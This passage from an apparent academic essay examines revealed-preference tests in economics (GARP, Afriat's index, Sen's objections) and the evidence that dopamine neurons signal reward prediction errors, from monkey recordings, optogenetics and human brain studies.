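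Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets the gap between the index and 1 as the fraction of income we have to let the consumer waste. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, make this more exact. Whatever the shopper's utility function is, in at least one week she could have done just as well for a third less. We can't tell which week from the receipts, because they don't show which basket she prefers. If she likes the coffee basket at least as much as the tea basket, she wasted $3 in week 2, when she paid $9 for the tea basket, and if she prefers the tea basket, she wasted $3 in week 1.

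Varian complains that a single score for the whole record doesn't identify the purchases that lowered it. It also doesn't show how often someone was inconsistent. A person who made our shopper's mistake once in a fifty-week record, and was consistent in the other 48 weeks, would also score 2/3.

The index can also miss a violation entirely. Suppose tea and coffee both cost $1 in week 1, so either basket costs $5, and the shopper takes the coffee basket. In week 2, with tea at $2 and coffee at $1, she pays $9 for the tea basket when the coffee basket costs $6. Her choices violate GARP. But if e is even slightly below 1, the week 1 comparison no longer counts, because the tea basket cost exactly as much as she spent. Her index is therefore 1, a perfect score. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows that any index will miss some violations if it gives all consistent purchases a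 perfect score and changes only slightly when the data change slightly.

### What a pass establishes

Suppose that our shopper had instead bought each basket when it was cheap: the tea basket for $6 in week 1 and the coffee basket for $6 in week 2. The other basket would have cost $9 each time, so neither purchase reveals anything about which she prefers. She passes GARP with an index of 1, and Afriat's method gives us utility functions that fit. With T packets of tea and C of coffee, here are two of them:

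- the smaller of T + 2C − 6 and 2T + C − 5
- the smaller of T + 2C − 5 and 2T + C − 6

The top function assigns the coffee basket a utility of 1 and the tea basket 0, and the bottom function does the reverse. Both fit her purchases perfectly, even though they rank the only two baskets she has ever bought in opposite orders.

Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain that economists usually work out bounds on which baskets of goods a person could regard as equally good, rather than look for a single utility function. The bounds can be far apart when there are few observed purchases. As the observations cover more and more prices and incomes, the bounds close in on a single answer, though that answer is still only a ranking of the baskets.

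Even loose bounds can produce predictions. Suppose tea and coffee both cost $1 next week and the same shopper has $5 to spend, so she can afford either of her old baskets. If she bought more than 4 packets of tea, she would contradict her choice in week 1, when she chose the tea basket even though the new basket would have been cheaper. Buying less than 1 packet would contradict her choice in week 2 for the same reason. If she is consistent, then, she will buy between 1 and 4 packets of tea. This prediction doesn't require us to decide between the utility functions, and it is enough for many economic purposes.

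Passing GARP doesn't show how a shopper decides. A shopper who has never compared tea with coffee might spend half her money on each because her mother did. With $12, when tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, she buys 6 packets of tea and 3 of coffee. She would have bought the same if she were maximizing T × C, the number of packets of tea multiplied by the number of packets of coffee. Her basket scores 18, whereas 4 of each, or 8 of tea and 2 of coffee, would score 16. Her choices match this maximization at all prices and incomes, so she would pass GARP however many receipts we collected. Her receipts are therefore consistent with Hayden and Niv's doubt that brains normally compare values.

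A failure also doesn't show that the brain has no scale of value. Our original shopper may have had coffee drinkers to stay in week 1 and tea drinkers in week 2. She may have taken the high price as a sign of quality, in which case her choices depended on a belief as well as on her tastes. Or a couple who take turns to shop could have produced the receipts, even if each of them is consistent. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that when economists treat a household as one person, the data often contradict the theory, and that economists have responded by modelling each member's own preferences and the bargaining between members.

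### The billiard player

In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson explained why utility functions can be useful even if they don't exist in anyone's head. Physicists find it useful to say that Galileo's ball rolls down a slope as if to minimize a certain integral, because they can derive many regularities from that one short statement. Nobody supposes that the ball has a goal. Samuelson had looked for a similarly compact description in his work on revealed preference.

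Milton Friedman's version, from 1953, is better known. He thought we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he plays as if he knew the relevant formulas, could estimate the angles by eye and could do the sums in an instant, although the player does nothing of the kind. We trust the prediction because someone who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought economists should likewise judge the maximisation hypothesis by its predictions, not by whether people think it describes them.

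The formulas describe the player's shots because he has practised on ordinary tables, and they can stop describing them in conditions he hasn't practised in. If we tilt the table by two degrees, the formulas will give the right shots as soon as someone enters the new angle, but the player will miss for some time. We could not have predicted this from his shots on the level table.

Camerer and colleagues have the same worry about consumers. They say that maximizing behaviour is most naturally explained by careful deliberation or learning from experience, and that past experience is of little help when prices, incomes and the available options change. Yet these are often the changes economists want to predict. The shopper who spends half her money on each drink would pass this test too, since her rule works at any price. But if a third drink came on the market, we couldn't predict her choices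 from T × C or from her mother's rule, and would have to find out why she follows the rule.

### Are brain data relevant to economics?

Camerer and colleagues argue that the "as if" approach made good sense while the brain was a black box, but that neuroscience is now showing how the brain works. They distinguish modest from radical uses of neuroscience. A modest use is to add its findings to an otherwise standard economic model. For example, studies of addiction suggest that environmental cues trigger craving and so increase demand. The radical use is to build a new theory. They argue that much behaviour comes from emotion and from fast, automatic processes, and that a theory that started from these facts would look quite unlike maximization.

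Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer answered them in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that economists were already debating in 2006. They argue that economics and psychology address different questions, and that a brain scan can't contradict an economic model because the model describes only what people choose, not how they choose.

One of their examples, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion (2015), is risk aversion. In economics, a person's degree of risk aversion is a fact about which gambles she accepts, so a doctor couldn't find it by examining her. They then argue that once a theory inspired by brain data has made its predictions, the brain data are irrelevant. If the theory predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices, and if it doesn't, the change to the theory is empty.

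The first part of this argument is hard to dispute. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* (2006), agrees that findings about one subject can't refute claims about a completely different one, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Camerer makes the same objection in *The case for mindful economics*, a direct reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, and adds that a definition can't be debated.

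His more interesting reply is that the dilemma assumes it is easy to test a theory against choices, when in practice there are too many theories and too few data. For example, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mixture they don't know, whichever colour they bet on. About a dozen theories can explain the basic pattern of this *ambiguity aversion*. Working out what each implies for asset prices or contracts, and then checking, would take a great deal of work. Camerer proposes taking a theory more seriously if it also fits what we know about the brain. Brain data would then help to decide which theories are worth testing, even if only choices count as evidence in the test itself.

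He also cites a case that Gul and Pesendorfer had challenged neuroeconomists to produce, in which researchers use brain imaging to get a number describing someone's choices. Ming Hsu and colleagues estimated each subject's ambiguity aversion from choices about money, and found that less averse people had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. They extrapolated this relationship to a person with no activity there and got a value of 0.85. They then tested patients with damage to the region, whose choices gave 0.82.

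One pair of matching numbers is weak evidence for a general method. Gul and Pesendorfer could also point out that the experiment followed their rules, since the researchers used choices both to calibrate the scans and to check the prediction. But the researchers could predict roughly how a patient would bet from the location of the patient's brain damage, before seeing the patient bet on anything. The doctor in Gul and Pesendorfer's example supposedly couldn't do this. The patients' choices gave the number its meaning, but the researchers had another way to estimate it.

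Past choices are also of limited use, Camerer notes, when a company or regulator needs to forecast demand for a kind of product that nobody has ever bought. Economists already rely on other evidence more than Gul and Pesendorfer allow. Schipper's *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (2009) argues that standard economic theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists use non-choice evidence to fill it in.

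Gul and Pesendorfer don't claim that the brain lacks a reward function, so psychologists still have good reason to look for one, even if their view of economics is right.

### Sen's objection

Both sides in that dispute assume that choices reveal what people prefer, but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that they often don't. In a 1977 essay, *Rational Fools*, he distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing that a stranger is being tortured makes you ill, and you help partly to feel better, you act from *sympathy*, because the stranger's suffering affects your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, you act from *commitment*. Someone who acts from commitment may choose an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have chosen.

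A man might join every strike at his workplace for thirty years because he thinks he owes it to his colleagues. He loses a month's pay each time, even though he dislikes picket lines and nobody would notice if he stayed away. Economists who observed him would assign him a utility function that ranks striking above working, and it would predict his choices well. They would be wrong to read it as a ranking of what makes his life go better, because striking leaves him worse off than working.

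A different difficulty is that politeness can make choices inconsistent. In an example that Sen used later, a dinner guest would like an apple but takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there were two, she would take one. Taking an apple when there are two suggests that she prefers an apple to nothing, while leaving the last one suggests the opposite. No utility function over "apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices.

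Economists usually answer that we have described her options badly. With one apple in the bowl, she could take *the last apple* or leave it for someone else, and with two she could take *an apple when another remains*. A guest who likes apples and dislikes looking greedy will rank *an apple when another remains* above nothing, and nothing above *the last apple*, so her choices are consistent. Economists can treat the striker similarly by assuming that he values loyalty as well as the things he buys with his wages.

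This is often right. In the guest's case, it even lets us make new predictions, that she will also decline the last biscuit and will take the last apple if she is alone in the kitchen. If she does neither, we have misunderstood her reasons.

But the same move can make any set of choices look consistent. Our tea and coffee shopper scored 2/3. If we say that coffee in a week when it is expensive is a different good from coffee in a week when it is cheap, perhaps because she enjoys the extravagance, then she never turned down in week 2 what she had bought in week 1, and her choices no longer conflict. If we describe each option so finely that it includes the occasion and everything else on offer, no option ever comes up twice. We can then give a utility of 1 to everything a person took and 0 to everything they left, and this function will fit all of their choices. A function built this way would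 fit even the choices of someone who flips coins, and we can't use it to predict anything, because it gives no utility to options the person hasn't yet faced.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Camerer cites research finding that people ate less beef when news outlets began calling bovine spongiform encephalopathy "mad cow disease". We could say that the new name gave people information, which Camerer doubts, or that it made the danger more vivid. We could also treat "beef with a risk of mad cow disease" and "beef with a risk of bovine spongiform encephalopathy" as different goods, and so still describe the consumers as rational. Few economists would want to go that far, but purchase records alone could not rule out this interpretation.

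Something other than the choices has to limit how we describe outcomes. The philosopher John Broome suggested treating two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care about being greedy at a dinner party, but not about which of two names a journalist used for the same disease. The rule seems sensible, but applying it requires a view about what people have reason to care about, which Samuelson had hoped to do without. A less ambitious economist can ask the guest why she left the apple, or watch her when she is alone. But asking her goes beyond choice data, and watching her alone helps only because we suspect that manners are involved.

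The striker is harder to deal with because he was never inconsistent. Adding loyalty to his utility function doesn't improve its predictions, which were already fine, and it represents his sacrifice as something he enjoyed on balance. A government that used the function to estimate how much he lost by striking might conclude that he was better off.

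## Evidence that dopamine signals reward prediction errors

An economist who records the striker's choices has no second measurement to check them against, but neuroscientists may have one in the activity of dopamine neurons. The evidence that these neurons signal δ, the reward prediction error, is strong in monkeys and rodents but much weaker in people.

### The 1997 recordings

Many neuroscientists once thought that dopamine was itself the brain's reward. On this view, as Caplin and Dean (2008) summarize it in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, dopamine converts experiences into a common scale, and animals act to get as much dopamine as they can. If so, a drop of juice should produce the same dopamine response whether or not the animal expects it.

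Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys. In one experiment, a thirsty monkey heard a tone and received fruit juice a little later. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived and did not respond to the tone. Once the monkey had learned that juice followed the tone, they fired at the tone and no longer at the juice. If the tone sounded and no juice followed, their background firing dropped at about the time the juice was due.

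The 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague drew on more than a decade of such work and matched these three patterns (a burst, no change and a dip) to temporal difference learning. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way. The rest did not, which was an early sign that dopamine neurons are not all alike. The bursts last one or two tenths of a second, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*.

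The dip in firing is the hardest pattern to explain in other ways. No new stimulus occurs when the juice fails to arrive, so the neurons must be responding to a difference between what the monkey expected and what it got. Neurons that signalled only surprise might also respond to missing juice, but we would expect them to fire more.

### Blocking, and a causal test

A recording can't show that an animal learns from the signal. To test that, researchers needed a case where an animal fails to learn because it has no prediction error, so that they could supply one.

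The psychologist Leon Kamin had found such a case in rats. Suppose a rat has thoroughly learned that a tone predicts sugar water. The experimenter then turns on a light together with the tone and gives the same sugar water. The rat learns almost nothing about the light, even though the light comes just before the sugar water every time. This effect, called *blocking*, showed that animals don't simply associate whatever occurs close together. If the experimenter changes the sugar water, for example by giving more of it, the rat starts to learn about the light.

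Prediction errors explain this. Suppose the sugar water is worth 1, the tone has a learned value of 1, the light has a learned value of 0, and the rat's prediction is the sum of the tone's and light's values. Then δ = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the light's value doesn't change. But if an experimenter added an artificial burst worth 0.5 when the sugar water arrived, δ would be 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the light's value would rise from 0 to 0.25, even though the rat got exactly the sugar water it expected.

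Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues carried out this experiment in 2013 using optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that a light pulse inside the brain makes them fire. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that earlier evidence was largely correlational because researchers could not control dopamine neurons with the right timing. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the added cue, even though blocking should have prevented it.

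Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, noted that natural rewards raise dopamine firing for only about 200 milliseconds. They found that imitating this burst in mice was enough to reinforce an action. In another experiment, researchers gave a monkey juice after each of two pictures, but stimulated its dopamine neurons after only one of them. The monkey came to prefer the picture followed by stimulation within 20 to 25 repetitions, and its dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to that picture. Inhibiting dopamine neurons has the opposite effect, much as a negative prediction error would.

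These experiments make it very hard to argue that dopamine bursts are a by-product of learning, but they are less decisive about what the bursts represent. Extra sugar also undoes blocking, so the stimulation might have worked as an extra reward, adding to *r* rather than to δ. An animal can learn to expect an extra reward, and the error it causes should then shrink to zero. If the stimulation adds to δ directly, expectation can't cancel it, and the cue's learned value should keep rising. Unblocking alone fits both accounts. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three later experiments in rats that fit neither account very well. Stimulation helped the rats associate cues with later events without giving the cues any value of their own.

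### Juice, bananas and marginal utility

So far, reward has been measured by the amount of juice. But a monkey may prefer one juice to another, and it may value a second helping less than the first. If dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting how much the animal values a reward, their responses should follow its preferences rather than the volume of juice.

*Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) tested this with different juices and levels of risk, using 77 neurons in two monkeys. For rewards of equal size, the dopamine responses followed the monkeys' ranking. The study also compared juice with banana, a better test of a common scale because food and drink differ more than two juices do. That comparison used 19 neurons in one monkey, and *Reward Bases*, which reanalyses the data, says that conclusions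 from it need further verification.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, went beyond an ordinal ranking and measured a cardinal utility function for each of two monkeys, using gambles much as Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed. They began with a gamble that gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml of blackcurrant juice with equal probability, and looked for the certain amount that a monkey liked equally well, which on one day was 0.76 ml. If we give 0.1 ml a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml must have a utility of 0.5. They then used a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, a gamble between 0.76 and 1.2 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.75, and so on.

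Both monkeys had S-shaped utility functions, shallow for small and large amounts and steep in between. The slope is what economists call *marginal utility*, the extra utility from a little more of something. Stauffer and his colleagues then stopped offering choices and recorded from 83 dopamine neurons as the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles:

| Possible outcomes | Average | Better outcome minus average | Slope of utility function | Size of burst for better outcome |
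|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The last column gives the response relative to baseline as a standardized effect size. The prediction error is the same in every row when measured in millilitres, but the middle row has the largest error in utility and also produced the largest burst. In another 37 neurons, responses to unpredicted juice rose with the amount along nearly the same curve as utility, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys.

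The dips in dopamine firing after worse-than-expected outcomes did not reliably follow the slope. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they have about five times as much room to speed up as to slow down, and a real relationship in the dips might be too small to see. Or losses may follow a different curve from gains.

Economists like Friedman treat diminishing marginal utility as an "as if" explanation of why people avoid risk. In this study, though, neurons' responses matched the curve inferred from choices even when the monkey had nothing to choose. Stauffer and his colleagues also fed the recorded responses into a simulated temporal difference learner. It came to value a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml above one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, as the monkeys did, although both average 0.65 ml. So dopamine could in principle train an animal to have the utility function that its choices reveal.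 They add that their data can't show that the utility function originates in dopamine neurons, which might receive it from elsewhere.

Preferences also vary from moment to moment. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, taught monkeys to bid for juice under rules that make it best to bid exactly what the juice is worth to the bidder. The monkeys' bids for identical amounts of juice varied, and their dopamine responses were larger when they bid more. This partly answers Hayden and Niv's complaint about circularity, because the bid and the dopamine response are measured separately on each trial. However, a more excited monkey might both bid more and have more active dopamine neurons, even if neither reflects value.

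### Revealed preference for neurons

Not every experiment includes bids or gambles. In a typical study of people, researchers assume that reward is proportional to money, use a learning rule to calculate what each person expected, and look for brain regions whose activity follows the resulting prediction error δ. The economists Caplin and Dean object that this tests the hypothesis and the assumptions together. If no region fits, the assumptions may be wrong, and even a region that fits may be following something else. When they simulated the task from one published study, the prediction error and the reward itself varied almost identically from trial to trial, so a region that tracked only money would have appeared to track the prediction error.

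Samuelson had faced the same difficulty with utility, which nobody can observe either, and Caplin and Dean borrowed his solution. They asked what pattern of responses would be impossible under every assignment of rewards and expectations, so they didn't have to decide in advance how rewarding $5 is.

They imagine a person who holds a lottery and then learns which prize it has paid. A prediction-error model fits the responses if we can give each prize a reward and each lottery a predicted reward such that three things hold. The response must rise with the reward of the prize, fall with the predicted reward of the lottery, and be the same whenever the prize is exactly as good as predicted. For lotteries that either win or lose $5, this is possible if and only if the responses satisfy three axioms:

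- *Coherent prize dominance.* If winning produces a larger response than losing in one lottery, it does so in every lottery in which both can happen. A brain region would violate this if it responded more to winning when the chance of winning was 25%, but more to losing when the chance was 75%.
- *Coherent lottery dominance.* If a win produces a larger response when the chance of winning is 25% than when it is 75%, so does a loss. A region would violate this if its response to wins shrank as the odds improved while its response to losses grew.
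- *No surprise equivalence.* Every fully expected prize produces the same response. A region would violate this if it responded more to a certain win than to a certain loss.

Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, states the axioms as conditions on a graph with the chance of winning on the horizontal axis and one line each for wins and losses. The lines must not cross, they must slope in the same direction, and their endpoints must match.

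The table shows how the axioms separate theories, assuming that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and people expect the average. It compares a prediction error with a signal of *salience* (here, the size of the surprise, whether good or bad) and a signal of reward alone.

| Outcome | Prediction error | Salience | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, with a 25% chance of winning | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
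| Win, with a 75% chance of winning | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Loss, with a 25% chance of winning | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss, with a 75% chance of winning | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Certain win | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction error satisfies all the axioms. Salience violates both dominance axioms, because an unlikely loss is as startling as an unlikely win. Reward alone violates the axiom called "no surprise equivalence".

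The test deliberately doesn't require the brain to subtract expected reward from actual reward, or people to expect the true average reward, so a failure rules out every prediction error model. With three or more prizes, any prediction error must still satisfy the axioms, but satisfying them no longer guarantees that a signal fits some prediction error model.

### The test in people

*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the axioms to brain scans. On each trial, a participant chose between two lotteries and then learned whether the chosen one had won or lost. The lotteries of interest had a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning $5, and otherwise lost $5. The researchers scanned 14 people and excluded two who moved too much. Dean reports 2,975 trials from the remaining 12, who each spent three hours in the scanner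 and earned between $100 and $230.

Rutledge and colleagues report that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula, part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, violated them, so no prediction-error model can account for it. Further analysis suggested that the anterior insula encodes something like salience.

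The insula's failure shows that the test can rule out a region. Passes are harder to interpret, because a region satisfies no surprise equivalence if the researchers find no difference between certain wins and certain losses, and noisy data make a difference easier to miss. The researchers also pooled the scans of the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum they examined most closely, as if they came from one person. Pooling can hide contradictions in individuals' data. Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, adds that the response in this region may be a mixture of two signals that differ in timing and size.

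*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) also tested the axioms. In the experiment, 17 people gambled for £1 at a time while sensors recorded the magnetic fields of their brains, which change much faster than scanners can follow. About 200 milliseconds after an outcome, separate signals reflected whether it was a win and how likely it had been. A signal that met all the axioms appeared only at about 320 milliseconds. The team also examined a well-known electrical response to feedback that many researchers had taken for a prediction error, but the responses to wins and to losses that make it up did not meet the axioms.

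Passing these tests reveals very little about people's rewards, because when the axioms hold for two prizes, any numbers can represent the prizes' rewards as long as the better prize gets the larger one. The accumbens data therefore establish only that these participants found winning $5 more rewarding than losing it. Caplin asks whether the "rewards" and "beliefs" recovered in this way are what people usually mean by those words, and suggests checking them against behaviour. A project at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, aims to do this by comparing preferences inferred from the ventral striatum with those people show in their choices. Its pilot, with 55 participants, covered only choices.

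### Measuring dopamine in people

None of these human studies measured dopamine. A scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the combined activity of many brain cells, whichever chemicals those cells release or receive. The striatum gets input from dopamine neurons but also from much of the cortex, so its activity could resemble a prediction error even if dopamine release there did not. Caplin and Dean acknowledge that observing these regions is not the same as observing dopamine.

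Drug experiments provide one link between dopamine and prediction errors. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave volunteers either L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, or haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers then learned by trial and error which symbols won or lost money. Those on L-DOPA learned to win more than those on haloperidol, but the two groups were about equally good at avoiding losses. The prediction-error signals in their striatum also differed in the expected direction. Talmi and colleagues count studies that combine drugs with brain scanning as support for a role for midbrain dopamine in these signals. But a pill acts throughout the brain for hours, so it can't isolate the effect of a dopamine burst that lasts a fifth of a second. It might also make people more eager to win, separately from any effect on learning.

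Measuring dopamine directly in a person requires an electrode in the brain, which is ethical only when the patient needs surgery anyway. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, by Kenneth Kishida and colleagues (2016), reports measurements from 17 people with Parkinson's disease as they played an investment game. The patients chose how much of their money to bet on a market, saw the price go up or down, and gained or lost in proportion.

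The patients' dopamine levels followed a combination of the ordinary prediction error and a *counterfactual* one, not the ordinary error alone. The counterfactual error is based on how much better or worse the outcome could have been. Suppose a patient has $100, bets 10% of it, and the market rises by 20%. She gains $2 but would have gained $20 by betting everything. If the market falls by 20%, she loses $2 but could have lost $20. A signal that combines both errors could fall after a win because she missed a larger gain, and rise after a loss because she avoided a larger one.

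Kishida and his colleagues suggest that either dopamine neurons normally behave like this and animal experiments had not looked for it, or there is another class of dopamine neurons that nobody has yet identified. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* proposes that the counterfactual part comes from a partner system whose activity runs nearly opposite to dopamine's and which is suited to predicting unpleasant events. The results are also harder to interpret because the patients had Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons.

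The original hypothesis could still be right. The researchers calculated prediction errors from money. If the patients found a small win disappointing when a large one had been possible, it was less rewarding than the researchers assumed. This would resemble Molinaro and Collins's proposal that people reward themselves for making the best available choice. Dopamine might then have been signalling an ordinary prediction error, but for a reward that depended partly on what else the patients could have won. Caplin and Dean's complaint about joint tests applies here as much as to brain scans.

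Later recordings have not settled the matter. In 2023 Paul Sands, Kishida and colleagues reported that dopamine in the striatum of surgical patients followed prediction errors for both rewards and punishments, at different times after the outcome. This is closer to the original hypothesis, though dopamine still did not follow a single δ. *The Search For Reward Prediction Errors in the Brain* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) describes an earlier study in which Max-Philipp Stenner and colleagues used electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of six people with epilepsy and found no unified prediction error. The electrodes measured electrical activity, not dopamine, so the result conflicts more with the brain scans than with the dopamine hypothesis.

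### Why the error does not reveal the reward function

If dopamine neurons signalled δ perfectly, in people as well as monkeys, something in the brain would have to supply *r*, but we still could not infer the reward function from the recordings. Researchers identify rewards by what animals do. Schultz, for example, counts anything that makes an animal come back for more as a reward. An experimenter who uses juice therefore already knows that the monkey will work for it, and the recordings don't show why.

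Even a complete record of prediction errors fits more than one reward function. For example, if a monkey has learned that a light predicts juice, its dopamine neurons respond with +1 to the light, 0 to the juice, and −1 if the juice fails to come. On the usual account, the juice has a reward of 1 and the light has only a learned value. But the monkey might instead have come to find the light itself rewarding, with a reward of 1, and a light without juice unpleasant, with a reward of −1. In that case, the juice adds no reward and the learned value after the light is 0, so the prediction errors are the same.

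| Event | δ if juice is the reward | δ if the light is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| No juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 + 0 − 0 = −1 |

The sums follow the formula for δ, with γ = 1. For any state, we can lower its learned value, raise the reward for entering it, and lower the reward for leaving it, all by the same amount, without changing any prediction error.

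Early in training, the neurons didn't respond to the light, which is some evidence that the monkey wasn't born liking it. But the recordings can't rule out that the monkey came to like the light during training, which is how Rigoli thinks animals acquire rewards. So he and someone who thinks rewards are innate could agree about every recording and still disagree about which events are rewards.

Giving juice without warning, as Stauffer and his colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. The monkey isn't expecting juice, so the learned value just before it arrives is close to zero, but the learned value just after may not be. The taste of juice might be rewarding in itself, or it might be a cue that water and sugar will soon reach the blood. As Caplin and Dean note, dopamine on this hypothesis effectively responds to unexpected changes in *lifetime* reward, and we can't tell from a burst how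 much of that reward has arrived and how much is still to come.

Knowing *r* for twelve amounts of juice also wouldn't tell us the rule that produced those values. The brain might reward volume, or movement towards a set point for water, and these rules would assign different rewards only once a thirsty monkey had nearly drunk its fill. Stauffer and his colleagues found that choices between gambles and certain juice did not depend significantly on how much juice the monkeys had already had that day. This doesn't support a set-point theory, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because the monkeys may never have been that close to full. To find the rule, an experimenter would have to change the animal's needs while keeping the juice and the animal's expectations the same, and see which changes alter the dopamine response.

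## Evidence that dopamine signals more than reward

Most of the evidence that dopamine signals reward prediction errors comes from simple tasks, such as waiting for juice after a tone. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly follows the standard model in tasks that a simple temporal difference learner could solve, and that discrepancies appear in tasks that require more. Dopamine could carry other signals alongside reward prediction errors, several such errors at once, or no such errors. A person might still have a reward function in any of these cases, but the less closely dopamine follows reward prediction errors, the less we can learn about that function from dopamine.

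### Errors about actions

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) tested whether some dopamine neurons signal an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its past behaviour predicted that action. Theories of habit had proposed such a signal because it would strengthen whatever an animal keeps doing, whether or not a reward follows.

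Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. They then had to choose the left or right port for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Suppose that a mouse goes left after low tones 50% of the time early in training and 95% of the time later, and that its expectation of water rises in the same way. These are its errors when it goes left:

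| | Reward prediction error | Action prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Early, water arrives | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early, no water arrives | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late, water arrives | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Late, no water arrives | −0.95 | 0.05 |

In mice, a fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in the ventral striatum reflected reward prediction errors, as expected. In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine instead rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain. This response shrank as the mouse learned, and it did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the same movement grew again, so the signal doesn't simply reflect movement.

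The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made choices towards one side. Over the session, the mice came to choose that side more often, although the stimulation did not affect the trial in which it occurred. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no effect, and mice did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation.

A learner with only this signal would repeat its early guesses forever. In simulations, such a learner never mastered the task, but an ordinary reward learner learned faster with the signal added. Mice seem to combine the two. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

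This signal satisfies the training claim, since it makes whatever the mouse just did more likely in similar circumstances. But it isn't a reward signal, so showing that a brain signal trains behaviour doesn't show that it carries reward. The experiment counts against the idea that all dopamine neurons broadcast one teaching signal, but not against reward functions, because something has to get the mouse choosing correctly before repetition can help.

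It may also help nativists explain behaviour that outlasts its rewards. Greenstreet and colleagues note that learned links between stimuli and actions can last more than 100 days without reinforcement in the equivalent part of the primate brain. A habit trained by repetition could therefore persist long after the rewards that started it. This is a plausible explanation of why a retired commuter still wakes at six, but not of why a widower applies his wife's wishes to situations that never came up in her lifetime.

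### Errors about neutral sounds

Defenders of the original hypothesis can treat the tail of the striatum as an exception because it is an unusual region, but they can't dismiss the nucleus accumbens, where reward prediction errors are clearest. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the accumbens and another part of the striatum as 14 rats heard pairs of sounds unrelated to food. Sound A always came before B, and C before D.

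At first, dopamine rose at every sound. The responses shrank with repetition, as they would if they signalled novelty, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict. The researchers then ran two further tests on new groups:

- They reversed the order for five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. Responses to B and D, which now came without warning, returned at once.
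- They swapped the second sounds for six rats, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine responses to B and D increased, although the rats knew both sounds well and still heard another sound before each.

In the main group, the researchers next paired B with food, and dopamine in the accumbens showed ordinary reward prediction errors. When the rats later heard A, they looked for food, even though food had never followed A. They had evidently learned that A leads to B and combined this with what they later learned about B.

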